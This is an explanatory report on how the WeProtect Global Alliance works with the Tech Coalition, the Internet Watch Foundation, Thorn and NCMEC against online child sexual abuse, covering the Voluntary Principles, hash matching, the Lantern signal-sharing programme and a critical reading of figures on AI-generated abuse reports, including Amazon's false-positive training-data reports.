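# How the WeProtect Global Alliance works with the Tech Coalition, the Internet Watch Foundation, Thorn and NCMEC

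## The Alliance and the organisations it works with

The WeProtect Global Alliance is an international membership organisation that works against the sexual exploitation and abuse of children online. Its members include governments, technology companies, charities and intergovernmental bodies, and numbered more than 350 by July 2026, according to the Alliance's *Member engagement*. The Alliance brings them together, publishes research and drafts guidance. It does not look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), take reports of it, remove it or build the software that detects it. CSAM means images, videos or other files that show the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a child.

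The Alliance depends on other organisations for all of that, and four have close ties to it. The Tech Coalition is an association of technology companies that share expertise on child safety. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK hotline that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, which companies and the public file through its CyberTipline. Thorn is a US charity that builds detection tools.

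### Origins, membership and money

The Alliance was formed by merging the Global Alliance Against Child Sexual Abuse Online, a project of the European Commission and the US Department of Justice, with the UK government's WePROTECT initiative. Wikipedia's article *WeProtect* dates the British launch to December 2014 and the merger to May 2016. UIA's yearbook entry *WePROTECT Global Alliance* gives a founding date of 5 December 2012 in Brussels, presumably that of the EU–US project. The Alliance has been independent since 2020. It is legally a Dutch foundation with a UK subsidiary company, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Who we are*.

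A Global Policy Board, chaired by Ernie Allen, a longtime child-protection executive, meets twice a year to agree the Alliance's direction. In June 2026 its members included people from the UK Home Office, the Australian eSafety Commissioner's office, UNICEF, Google, Snap and Thorn, while WeProtect Global Alliance's *Governance* page listed the holder of the US government seat as "to be confirmed". Joanna Shields, who founded WePROTECT, and Iain Drennan, the Alliance's executive director, are both directors of the foundation.

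Membership has more than doubled since 2020, and nearly all of the growth has come from companies and civil society organisations. In March 2020 the Alliance had 97 governments, 25 technology companies and 30 civil society organisations, according to the Government of Canada's *Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse*, a set of principles for companies that the Alliance promotes. By January 2024 it had 102 countries, 70 companies, 94 civil society organisations and 10 intergovernmental bodies, according to the EU register entry in LobbyFacts' *WeProtect Global Alliance*. Total membership reached 345 at the end of 2025, according to the Alliance's *Reflections on 2025* (2025), and passed 350 in the following months.

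Such totals measure reach but give little indication of effort. The board was already discussing in June 2021 how membership commitments could balance a "big tent" with actionable results (WeProtect Global Alliance, 2021). In December 2025 it adopted a three-year strategy that shifts the emphasis from the "breadth" of the membership to the "depth" of its engagement. Under the new model, members will join at a Provisional, Core or Strategic level (WeProtect Global Alliance, 2025). They will not have to pay a fee, but the Alliance will encourage contributions in money, in kind or in expertise. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Strategy and impact* lists the strategy's three pillars for 2026 to 2028 as convening, knowledge sharing and impact.

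The Alliance charges no fees and depends on donations and grants. Its income fell from €2.01 million in 2024 to €1.68 million in 2025, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Annual report 2025*. Government grants fell from about €527,000 to €114,000, or 7% of income, although more than 100 governments have joined the Alliance. Other non-profit organisations gave €1.2 million, and private individuals, who had given nothing the year before, gave €250,000. The Oak Foundation and the EU are among the funders of particular projects. The board has set a target of £10 million by 2029. Spread evenly over four years, that would be £2.5 million a year, well above what the Alliance raised in 2025.

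### How the Alliance acts

Most of the Alliance's regular business goes through three standing groups. Companies use the Private Sector Reference Group to compare practice and comment on the Alliance's plans. Jacqueline Beauchere, Snap's global head of platform safety, chairs it, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Technology companies*. Charities have the Civil Society Reference Group, led by Guillaume Landry, who runs the child-protection network ECPAT International. Governments have the Global Taskforce on Child Sexual Abuse Online. Each group meets about twice a year, so members can have little formal contact with the Alliance, though they also have webinars, working groups and a closed chat forum.

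The Global Taskforce dates from the Alliance's June 2022 summit. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Taskforce on Child Sexual Abuse Online* lists 17 governments as founders, alongside the European Commission as chair and the African Union as vice-chair. The 17 included Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, the five countries that had published the Voluntary Principles two years earlier. The Taskforce looks for gaps between national laws that offenders could exploit. Other government forums, such as the G7 and the Five Country Ministerial, can also contribute to the Alliance's strategy through it. More than 20 government representatives now take part, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Governments taking a global stand*.

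The Alliance's main tool for governments is the Model National Response, a framework that a country can compare with its own arrangements to see which protections it lacks. The WeProtect Global Alliance makes clear that governments write the laws and national police forces investigate the crimes, and it cannot compel either to act. At the 2022 summit it launched a large review of the framework, which found good practice in many countries and much work still to do. The Alliance credits the framework with helping many countries make progress, but the finding of good practice does not establish this by itself, since some of those countries might have done the same without the framework.

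More than 1,000 people attended the next summit, in Abu Dhabi and online, in December 2024. The summit's call to action asked governments to invest in prevention along the lines of the Model National Response (WeProtect Global Alliance, *Focus on the Future*). Between summits, the Alliance publishes research, including a Global Threat Assessment every two years, and argues for legislation. In June 2026, it welcomed a political agreement on an EU criminal law that covers AI-generated abuse material, and urged EU leaders to be bold in negotiating a further regulation on child sexual abuse (WeProtect Global Alliance, 2026).

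### What the four partners do

Like the Alliance, the Tech Coalition works by bringing people together, but it admits only companies. Its more than 60 members talk under a non-disclosure agreement, and the Coalition does not lobby. Its president, Sean Litton, defended this arrangement in an interview with Harris (2024), in *Impunity has to be addressed*, saying that companies speak more openly when only industry is in the room and become guarded when others join. Litton works for the industry and has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the Alliance's broader membership makes companies less candid when they sit beside regulators and campaigners.

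Litton also said that companies are detecting and reporting more and more material, with millions of reports going to NCMEC, and that police forces say the volume overwhelms them. Better detection therefore helps only as far as someone can act on the reports. This favours the Alliance, which at least has the governments responsible for police budgets among its members, over an association of companies that doesn't lobby and can do little about those budgets.

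The IWF, NCMEC and Thorn deal directly with child sexual abuse material. The IWF takes anonymous reports from the public, as IWF's *Eliminating Child Sexual Abuse Online* explains, and identifies and removes abuse imagery. Its own membership grew to 228 companies in 2025, according to IWF's *Our Members*. NCMEC receives the reports that US companies have to make by law. Thorn's product for online platforms, Safer, has more than 60 customers, and more than 700 law enforcement agencies use Thorn's software tools, according to Thorn's *We're transforming how the world protects kids*. Thorn's income comes from donations and its products.

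### Hash matching and its limits

Much of the automated detection in this field relies on hash matching. Once an analyst has confirmed that a file is CSAM, software converts it into a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and the hash goes onto a list. A platform computes the hash of each new upload and compares it with the list. A match indicates that the upload is a confirmed file or, with some kinds of hash, a close copy of one. The platform needs only the hashes, so it does not have to keep any abuse images for comparison. IWF's *Image Intercept* describes a tool of this type that small businesses can get from the IWF.

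Hash matching finds only known material. Somebody must find a file, review it and record its hash before it can be matched, so the method cannot detect a photograph that an offender took this morning. New material is often the most urgent because, as the five governments observe in the Voluntary Principles, it is more likely to point to ongoing abuse and to a child whom nobody has yet identified. They therefore ask companies to deal with known and new material under separate principles.

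Generative AI widens this gap. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM created or altered with generative AI, whether it depicts a real child or an invented one. Every file a model produces is new, so hash matching can't catch it until someone has reported it and added its hash to a list. To find new files, platforms need classifiers, which are AI models that estimate from an image's content whether it is likely to be CSAM. Thorn develops these with support from the funder Safe Online, as End Violence's *Thorn (Global)* describes. Someone still has to check a classifier's results, because they are only estimates.

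### The path of one image

Suppose a user uploads a known abuse image to Amazon Photos, a storage service. Thorn's Safer computes the image's hash and finds it on a list. A human reviewer at Amazon views the image and confirms the match, and Amazon reports it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC makes the report available to the police, who decide whether to investigate.

The image may also come to light when somebody sees it online and reports it to the IWF, which notifies Amazon. Amazon's staff review the image, take it down and send their own report to NCMEC. In 2025 Amazon took 1.22 days on average to act on a report from a hotline. A company that takes part in Lantern, the Tech Coalition's programme for sharing signals, can also alert other platforms, which then run their own investigations.

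The Alliance has no operational part in either sequence and does not receive the image, the hash or the report. Any influence it has comes earlier, perhaps through a law that a government passed after working through the Model National Response, or a practice that a company learned from another member.

### Formal ties

WeProtect Global Alliance's *Civil society* lists the IWF and NCMEC among the Alliance's civil society members, but not Thorn or the Tech Coalition. Thorn may still be a member, because the Alliance also counts makers of safety technology among its company members. Either way, Thorn has a stronger position than most members, since its chief executive, Julie Cordua, sits on the Global Policy Board. Neither the IWF nor NCMEC has its own seat on the board, though the director of INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, has one. Thorn and the Alliance also published the *Evolving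 Technologies Horizon Scan* together, which reviews technologies that carry risk or promise for child safety. Thorn (2024) announced it on the first day of the Abu Dhabi summit.

The Alliance describes the Tech Coalition as a partner. Their relationship dates back to at least 2020, when the Coalition restructured itself under a plan named Project Protect and made the Alliance its lead partner for collective action, according to Wikipedia's article *Technology Coalition*. The Coalition presented Lantern at an Alliance webinar in February 2026, according to the slides for WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2025 exploring the prevention framework* (2026).

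Several people hold positions in more than one of these organisations. Emily Cashman Kirstein of Google chairs the Tech Coalition's board and Beauchere of Snap is its secretary, and both sit on the Alliance's board. Allen, the Alliance's chair, is a director of Thorn and, according to an earlier Alliance board list, a former head of NCMEC. This overlap makes coordination easier, but it also means that when one of these organisations praises another, the praise rarely comes from an outsider.

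The partners have ties with one another that do not involve the Alliance. NCMEC sponsored the creation of the Tech Coalition in 2006, and according to Litton, the Coalition incorporated separately five to ten years later. The two still work together, and NCMEC (2026) promotes Pathways, a free Tech Coalition programme that teaches companies skills such as filing useful CyberTipline reports. More than 80 companies have taken part.

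Amazon has links to all five organisations. It belongs to the Alliance, sits on the boards of NCMEC and the Tech Coalition, and acts on notices from the IWF. It uses Thorn's software and helps keep it running by giving Thorn credits for Amazon's cloud services. It also gives NCMEC millions of dollars' worth of these credits.

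## Company commitments: the Voluntary Principles and the Tech Coalition

The Alliance cannot compel companies to act, so it depends on their voluntary commitments. It promotes the 11 Voluntary Principles, which Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published on 5 March 2020.

The process began in London on 30 July 2019, when ministers from the five countries met senior representatives of Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Roblox, Snap and Twitter, according to Security Magazine's *DOJ and DHS announce initiative to combat online child sexual exploitation*. The governments then drafted the principles in consultation with the six companies and other experts. They launched the principles at the US Department of Justice, and all six companies endorsed them, according to the Home Office's *Five Countries and tech firms agree groundbreaking principles to keep children safe*. A public endorsement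 does not show that a company has carried out the principles.

The principles fall under seven themes:

| Theme | No. | What companies undertake to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent child sexual abuse material | 1 | Seek to keep known CSAM off their services |
| | 2 | Seek to identify new CSAM and stop it spreading |
| Target online grooming and preparatory behaviour | 3 | Seek to combat grooming and other preparation for abuse |
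| | 4 | Seek to combat the advertising, recruiting or procuring of children for abuse |
| Target livestreaming | 5 | Seek to combat the use of livestreams for abuse |
| Search | 6 | Seek to keep abuse out of search results and automatic suggestions |
| A specialised approach for children | 7 | Seek to adopt stronger safety measures for children |
| Victim/survivor considerations | 8 | Seek to act on material that may look legal but has a link to abuse |
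| Collaborate and respond to evolving threat | 9 | Seek to take account of changing threats when designing products |
| | 10 | Support the sharing of expertise, data and tools |
| | 11 | Seek to publish or share meaningful data regularly |

Principle 8 covers material such as an ordinary-looking photograph from a series that also shows the child's abuse. Under the first five principles, companies also commit to enforcing their own terms of service and reporting what they find to the authorities.

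The eleven principles use soft language. Ten begin with "Companies seek to", and the other, on sharing expertise, applies only "where appropriate and feasible". None sets a target or a deadline. The Government of Canada explains that the relevant principles depend on each company's own risks, and that companies may take account of technical limits, resources and privacy. This lets a games company and a web host sign the same document, but makes it hard to show that either has broken it.

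### Promotion and endorsements

The five governments asked the Alliance to promote the principles worldwide, connect experts and look for gaps in the global response. The six companies did much of the early promotion. They wrote a guide for companies considering endorsement, which the Alliance put on its website, and in February 2021 they held a webinar with the Alliance for its industry members. *Turning principles into action* (Thomas, 2021) gives the results of polls at the event. Although the principles had been launched nearly a year earlier, 24% of participants had known little or nothing about them before the webinar. By the end, 76% thought it quite or very likely that their companies would consider putting them into practice within 12 months. Agreeing that a company is likely to consider the principles is a weak commitment, and the participants were already interested enough to attend.

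Other companies signed up gradually. TikTok committed to the principles in March 2020 and joined the Alliance that June, according to *TikTok joins WePROTECT Global Alliance to combat online child sexual exploitation* (Keenan, Collins and Manjunath, 2020). The G7 interior ministers added their support, and 16 companies had endorsed the principles by March 2022, according to the *5 Country Ministerial Statement on the Second Anniversary of the Launch* (Five Country Ministerial, 2022). Fifteen of the Alliance's industry members and 13 members of the Tech Coalition had not. The Five Country ministers wrote of the companies that had endorsed the principles, "We trust each company is taking action to implement the Principles", and asked for more information. This suggests that they had no systematic way to check.

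On its website, the WeProtect Global Alliance lists the members that have endorsed the principles and warns that a listing does not mean a company has implemented them. The Alliance promotes the principles, but a working group of the five governments still leads on them. It is unclear how companies sign up, because the UK government's guidance, last updated in March 2022, directs them to the Alliance, while the Alliance directs them to the Home Office.

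### Project Protect and the Coalition's progress reports

The Tech Coalition backed the principles from the start. In *'Five Eyes' and Eleven (11) Principles*, a March 2020 commentary on the launch, John Carr called the Coalition's existence since 2006 "somnambulant". Within months, the Coalition announced Project Protect, a plan to rebuild itself. It had 18 members at the time, according to the technology site 9to5Mac.

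Project Protect had five pillars: new technology, collective action, independent research, knowledge sharing, and transparency. The Tech Coalition also promised to serve as the Alliance's industry reference group, through which companies would work with the Alliance's other members, and to publish annual progress reports that referred to the Voluntary Principles.

The first of these promises seems to have lapsed. The Alliance now has its own Private Sector Reference Group, and the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* mentions neither the Coalition's old role nor the Voluntary Principles. The two organisations still cooperate in other ways. For instance, Jess Lishak of the Coalition sat on the steering committee for the Alliance's latest Global Threat Assessment.

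The annual reports have continued, but they measure progress in "mileposts", which are practical improvements that members record in a voluntary survey. Members completed 317 in 2025, up from 122 the year before, and 54 of the 57 companies that answered the survey completed at least one. Some of the rise may be due to the 13 of the Coalition's 60 members that joined during 2025, since newcomers may have more of the basic steps still to take. Mileposts also count only what companies have installed or changed, so they do not measure whether harm to children fell.

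Other figures from the survey relate to particular principles. For known material (Principle 1), 37 members use PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching tool, though 13 have no hash matching for video. For new material (Principle 2), the number of members with image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025. Only 12 members use classifiers that detect grooming (Principle 3), although 34 look for suspicious behaviour by other means. Formal reviews for safety by design, which means building protections into a product during development, are carried out by 49 members. The companies reported these figures themselves, and because the figures are totals, outsiders cannot use them to judge any one company.

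The Tech Coalition's *Trust framework* (2025), a voluntary guide to transparency reports, draws more clearly on the principles and cites Principle 11. It asks every company to publish how much abusive content it acted on, how many accounts it acted against, and how many reports it made to the authorities. The five governments had pressed for baseline measures of this kind in 2022. In 2025, 25 coalition members followed the framework fully and 17 in part.

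### The AI briefings

From late 2023 the Coalition held a series of meetings at which companies discussed generative AI with police, governments and charities. Representatives of 26 member companies attended the first, in Washington in December 2023. The Tech Coalition announced that the companies included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to the Tech Coalition (2024), the Alliance, the IWF, NCMEC, the Home Office and 14 companies attended the second, in London in 2024. The third, in Brussels later that year, brought 12 companies together with EU institutions, Europol, Interpol and INHOPE.

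A further briefing in Singapore drew more than 85 people from 16 countries, including representatives of 25 companies, UNICEF and the Australian eSafety Commissioner's office. Generative AI was on the agenda, but the new projects that came out of the briefing mostly concerned livestreaming and grooming, according to the Tech Coalition's *Insights to Action*. One was a classifier to detect grooming in Korean, since most such tools work only in English.

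The most useful product of the briefings is probably a template for reporting AI cases to NCMEC. The CyberTipline has a box for marking that a report involves generative AI, but not how, so investigators may not know whether a model produced an image or blocked the request. The Coalition developed the template with advice from NCMEC, then sought comments from the UK's National Crime Agency, Interpol and Europol. Companies use it to provide details such as the user's prompt, the model's output and whether the content has appeared on other platforms. NCMEC is now changing the CyberTipline to accept more structured reports of this kind, drawing on the Coalition's work.

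A second template covers red teaming, in which a developer's own testers try to get a model to produce harmful output so that they can fix its weaknesses. These tests sometimes produce AI-generated CSAM. A report about such an image has no ordinary suspect, and the template makes this clear so that police do not waste time looking for one. The Coalition plans a third template for abuse material that companies find in their training data.

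The Coalition also promised its members guidance on how to test models for these risks, with advice from the US Department of Justice. This guidance was not meant for other developers, but the Coalition planned to publish red-teaming guidance in 2026. It reported that 25 members used red teaming in 2025.

The third result was research. The Tech Coalition announced in Brussels that its fund with Safe Online had awarded three grants on generative AI. The University of Kent is studying how AI-generated CSAM may change the attitudes and behaviour of people who seek out abuse material. Western Sydney University and SaferNet Brasil are asking young people about their experience of AI. The fund has put over $2.75 million into 16 projects across all subjects, a modest sum for an association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Some of the research has led to product changes.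 After an earlier Kent project, Google redesigned the warnings it shows to people who search for CSAM. The Coalition reports a measurable fall in such searches but gives no figure.

### How Lantern works

Offenders often meet a child on one platform, move the conversation to another and take payment on a third, so each company sees only part of the crime. Lantern is meant to help companies connect these parts by sharing signals, such as hashes, web addresses and usernames.

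The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes how companies used Lantern in one case. After a request from police, Meta investigated a man who was sharing abuse material and appeared to be arranging payments. It reported the case to NCMEC and uploaded signals to Lantern, which runs on a system that Meta provides. Block, a payments company, checked the signals against its own records and found 18 linked accounts on its Cash App service. It closed them and told the authorities. Microsoft took action against several Xbox accounts. Police later confirmed that Meta's information had contributed to several arrests.

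Staff must review a signal before they upload it to Lantern, and each company that receives it must investigate and find a breach of its own rules before acting, so Lantern does not close accounts automatically. These checks protect users from another company's mistakes, but they also delay action until someone has time to investigate.

By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled, three of them financial institutions. The results for the year look odd beside those in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*:

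| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New signals | nearly 300,000 | 983,602 |
| Accounts that companies acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses blocked or removed | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content removed | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| AI-related signals | 327 | 5,641 |

Signals more than tripled, but action against accounts fell by more than two-thirds, even though 21 companies shared outcomes in 2025, up from nine, which should have raised the totals. Changes in how companies count may explain the fall, especially if one large company changed its method. The Coalition cautions that such changes can distort comparisons between years, and that the totals are minimums because companies report these outcomes voluntarily.

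How useful a signal is probably also depends on its type. About 96% of the signals in 2025 were web addresses or hashes, and fewer than 1% contained information about an account. The Coalition wants companies to send more account information and more recent signals, because older signals often concern activity that the recipient has already dealt with. The number of signals is therefore a poor measure of what Lantern achieves.

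Lantern now carries AI-related signals, but all 5,641 were web addresses from social media companies. The most common were links to "nudify" services, which alter photographs to make people appear naked. Lantern also received 32,729 signals in a category that combines search keywords with AI prompts, without a breakdown between the two. The Coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI services in 2026.

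Sharing these signals carries the risk that the offender is also a child. BSR, a consultancy that reviewed the practice for the Coalition, observed that AI makes this more likely. Under a rule introduced in 2025, companies must take extra care to verify signals about suspects who are minors, and share them only with the company directly concerned.

### Voluntary or binding

Carr welcomed the Voluntary Principles in 2020 as a global benchmark. He argued that nobody could dismiss such measures as unreasonable or unworkable once six large companies had endorsed them. His main criticism was that nobody had the means to make sure the principles were carried out. In his view, the five governments had no system for monitoring progress, the Coalition seemed too weak, and the Alliance's structure limited what it could do. He wanted an independent observatory, run by civil society, to monitor the companies.

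His view of the Coalition is out of date, since the group now has 60 members and a working system for sharing signals. His point about monitoring has held up better, because companies still report on themselves and the Alliance's list records only which companies support the principles.

Carr also noticed that the principles do not mention encryption. In December 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, began encrypting messages end to end by default, so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2025* (2025) lists the spread of such encryption as one likely cause of a fall in reports to NCMEC. Under Principle 9, companies should consider both children's safety and users' privacy, but they decide how to balance the two. Meta could therefore introduce default encryption and remain an endorser in good standing.

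The same assessment contains two figures that critics of the voluntary approach can use. The first is that 60% of the top 50 content-sharing platforms publish no information on how they address child sexual exploitation. This figure is out of date and somewhat overstated. It comes from the OECD's *Transparency reporting on child sexual exploitation and abuse online* (2023), which found that 20 of the 50 issued a transparency report on the subject. A platform without such a report may still publish its rules. The OECD's *Transparency reporting on child sexual exploitation and abuse online 2025* (2025) found that the number had risen to 25. Half of the largest platforms therefore still had no report five years after Principle 11 asked for regular data, and the OECD found that the existing reports use such different measures that they are difficult to compare.

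The second figure is that only nine of the 20 countries in the Alliance's Global Taskforce (45%) impose formal reporting duties on technology companies. The share elsewhere may well be lower, because these governments chose to join a group working on this problem. But the figure is a share of countries, not users, and the US reporting duty alone covers many of the largest platforms.

Industry representatives interviewed for the assessment replied that voluntary systems can be more agile and responsive. The AI reporting template supports their claim, because the Coalition promised to work on it in December 2023 and had a version ready by the London briefing the following year, a pace few legislatures could have matched. But agility helps only when a company wants to act. Another industry interviewee admitted that businesses "often don't do it unless they have to", and the assessment found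 broad agreement that binding duties are needed.

In its annual report, the Coalition itself credits regulation with speeding up the adoption of age checks, and notes that members improved their transparency reports in response to the EU's Digital Services Act. Binding rules also have drawbacks. One civil society interviewee warned the Alliance's researchers that some mandatory reporting laws can inadvertently restrict prompt voluntary reports, and an industry expert wanted legal protection for companies that test new detection tools.

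The governments behind the principles never meant to rely on them alone. When the Home Office announced their launch in 2020, it also promised a law giving companies a duty of care, and the UK passed its Online Safety Act in 2023. Australia has made part of Principle 11 compulsory. Its regulator, eSafety, requires Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to answer questions about how they deal with child sexual abuse, according to *Periodic notice Report 2*. Four of those companies were among the six that first endorsed the principles.

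A company that ignores a notice risks a fine of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published 2nd transparency report on child sexual exploitation* (2026). The regulator's report on the first half of 2025 found some improvements, including wider detection of known material and faster handling of reports at Snap. The notices may not have caused these improvements, since the same companies also face new rules in Europe. But through the notices the regulator gets answers from named companies, which the Voluntary Principles have never guaranteed.

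## Figures on AI-generated abuse material: NCMEC, the IWF and Thorn

The Alliance depends on its partners for the AI figures in its Global Threat Assessment, and each measures something different. NCMEC counts the reports that companies and the public send it, the IWF counts images and videos that its analysts have assessed, and Thorn surveys young people about their own experience.

A team at Columbia University's CPC Learning Network, a research group on child protection, wrote the 2025 edition, which the Alliance released on 11 December 2025. The team reviewed English-language work from January 2023 to October 2025, interviewed 32 people from different sectors and surveyed 77 experts on prevention. It took the AI figures from material the partners had already published, so any ambiguity in the originals carried over. The partners also had some influence on the work, as Dan Sexton, the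 IWF's chief technology officer, and Jess Lishak of the Tech Coalition sat on the steering committee, and the team consulted NCMEC among other organisations.

In the WeProtect Global Alliance's assessment, the Columbia team warns that figures from NCMEC, the IWF and the hotline network INHOPE "cannot be meaningfully combined", because the three collect them for different purposes and by different methods. The team also cautions that trends in reports depend more on the capacity to detect and report abuse than on how much abuse there is. INHOPE's hotlines received more than 2.5 million reports in 2024, over twice as many as the year before, but 1.6 million of them came from a single member in Bulgaria. A single contributor had a similar effect on NCMEC's AI figures in 2025.

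### NCMEC's AI reports

A CyberTipline report is a notice of suspected exploitation and can contain many files or none. Companies can also bundle related reports into one. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and five companies sent more than three-quarters of them, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

NCMEC began tracking reports with a link to generative AI in January 2023. It counted 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. That is a rise of about 1,325%, the figure at the top of WeProtect Global Alliance's press release for the launch, *Experts unveil practical plan to end technology-facilitated child sexual abuse crisis* (2025).

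In its press release, the Alliance describes the 1,325% rise as an increase in reports "linked to AI-generated child sexual abuse material", although NCMEC counts reports with any link to generative AI. The Alliance later cites the 1,325% again when it writes of an "explosion" in the creation and distribution of CSAM, without mentioning that the figure covers only reports with an AI link. Total CyberTipline reports fell that year from 36.2 million to 20.5 million, which the Columbia team attributes largely to bundling and encryption.

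The assessment also gives a figure of 440,419 reports "involving AI-generated child sexual exploitation content" for the first half of 2025, up from 6,835 in the same months of 2024, which would be a 64-fold rise. The Columbia team called the figure preliminary, but it was also misdescribed, because most of these reports had nothing to do with AI-generated content.

### Amazon's reports

The New York Times had already covered the surge in July 2025, under a headline describing AI-generated abuse images as "flooding the Internet". It gave a slightly different total of 485,000 AI-related reports from companies in the first half of the year, including 380,000 from Amazon.

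Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon's reports to NCMEC came from scanning data it planned to use for training AI models, nearly all of it from outside the company (also published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Amazon removed anything that matched a list of known CSAM hashes and reported the matches. A spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material.

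Most of the matches turned out to be wrong. Amazon had set its scanner to accept loose matches so that it would miss as little as possible. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that April, Amazon (2026) said it had made 1,098,047 of these reports in 2025. Human reviewers had since confirmed only 4,376 as CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. If the same rate held in the first half of the year, about 1,500 of the 380,000 reports concerned real CSAM.

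Excluding the reports that Amazon withdrew also lowers the CyberTipline's total for 2025 from 21.3 million to about 20.3 million, which turns a modest rise on 2024 into a slight fall. NCMEC's report on 2025 describes Amazon's submissions as potential CSAM from training data and, as of May 2026, did not mention the false positives.

NCMEC told the Senate that police could not act on any of the 1.1 million reports, even those based on correct matches, because Amazon had supplied no location or suspect. Amazon says its Photos service, where staff check matches before reporting them, reported 21,437 images in 2025. By August 2026, Amazon had also introduced human review for its training data and begun to include the files and their web addresses in its reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

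### The dispute over the generative AI flag

On the day Bloomberg's article came out, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn complained to NCMEC about its reporting form for companies. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she argued that companies used the single "Generative AI" box to mean too many different things. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking the box means that a file probably contains AI-generated content, but companies also tick it for blocked requests and for known CSAM that they find in training data.

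NCMEC staff had explained this problem to Pfefferkorn and colleagues in an interview in February 2025, months before the half-year figures came out without a breakdown. The researchers reported it that May, so the Columbia team could also have known about it, although only Amazon and perhaps NCMEC could have known what Amazon's reports contained. Pfefferkorn worried most that legislators would base policy on a false picture. The press release for one US Senate bill had already cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate.

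NCMEC replied that its changes to the CyberTipline were at an early stage and would take several years. It also argued that a better form would not help much if companies left out the details. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash, and NCMEC had learned of the false positives only the week before.

Pfefferkorn has the stronger case on the AI figures. A short menu on the reporting form would have let Amazon mark the material it found as training data, and the Tech Coalition's reporting template shows that companies can agree on such details. NCMEC is right about the false positives, because no form could have revealed errors that Amazon had not yet checked for.

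### The 1.5 million reports of 2025

In March 2026 NCMEC gave the Senate a breakdown of all the AI-related reports it had received in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) lists these categories:

| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
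| Use of AI with an existing CSAM file | over 145,000 |
| An AI link, but too little information to tell what it was | over 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate AI-generated CSAM | over 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

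Fewer than one in 200 of the 1.5 million reports therefore clearly concerned someone who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC prefers a broader figure of 182,000, which covers possessing, generating and attempting to generate it. But almost 80% of those reports are in the category for existing CSAM files, and the breakdown doesn't show how often AI produced a new image in these cases. The number of reports involving AI-generated CSAM could be almost anywhere between 7,000 and 182,000, or higher if many of the 133,000 unclear reports also involved it.

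Before this breakdown appeared, Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume" and that the massive increase had never happened. That conclusion probably went too far. It relied on a remark by Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The categories that exclude Amazon total about 330,000 reports, so McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, though even those came to more than 12,000.

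The flag also misses many AI-generated files. NCMEC's own staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received from 2023 to 2025 as AI-generated, while companies marked just over 11,000. A count based on companies' labels can therefore be far too high for reports and far too low for files. NCMEC's figure is the better guide to how much AI-generated CSAM it receives, since its staff have looked at the material, but it isn't split by year, so it can't establish a trend. It is also a small fraction of all the files NCMEC receives, as companies sent in 61.8 million in 2025 alone.

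### The 2024 figure and the missing correction

Amazon's reports may also have inflated the Alliance's 1,325% figure. Pfefferkorn found that Amazon AI Services, the account Amazon uses for its training data, filed 30,759 reports in 2024. It is unclear how many carried the generative AI flag. If all of them did, they made up 46% of the 67,000, and everyone else sent about 36,000. That would still be nearly eight times the 2023 total, so Amazon cannot explain the whole rise. The 2023 total was also very small. Few companies had AI products or a habit of reporting on them that year, and the option to mark individual files as AI-generated arrived only in October.

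The Alliance published its assessment seven weeks before Bloomberg's article, so the error about the first half of 2025 is understandable. The Alliance has since had time to correct it, but its web page *Artificial Intelligence and GenAI*, updated on 8 July 2026, has no correction and does not mention Amazon. The page's statistics are older still, with a CyberTipline total from 2023 and an undated IWF count of AI images on one forum.

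### What the IWF counts

The IWF's figures are much smaller than NCMEC's and easier to interpret, because an analyst has assessed whether each item is illegal and how realistic it is. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that UK law treats AI images that are indistinguishable from photographs in the same way as real ones, and that the IWF adds them to its lists of hashes and web addresses. Drawings, cartoons and obviously computer-made images come under a separate law. The IWF calls these "prohibited" and counts them separately, recording only 82 in 2025.

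The analyst also has to decide whether AI made the image. Signs include visible mistakes and a statement from the victim, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). Analysts used to look for an unnaturally polished finish, but the IWF found in 2025 that many AI images are now as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs, which makes them harder to identify. The IWF has probably counted some AI-generated material as real photographs in its statistics, and the number is likely to grow as the models improve.

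The IWF has monitored AI-generated material since early 2023. Its early research included counts of what appeared on a single forum in one month, and the Alliance quotes two of these, one of more than 20,000 images and one of more than 3,500. They are snapshots and do not amount to a trend. The annual figures are more useful:

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | – |
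| Images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
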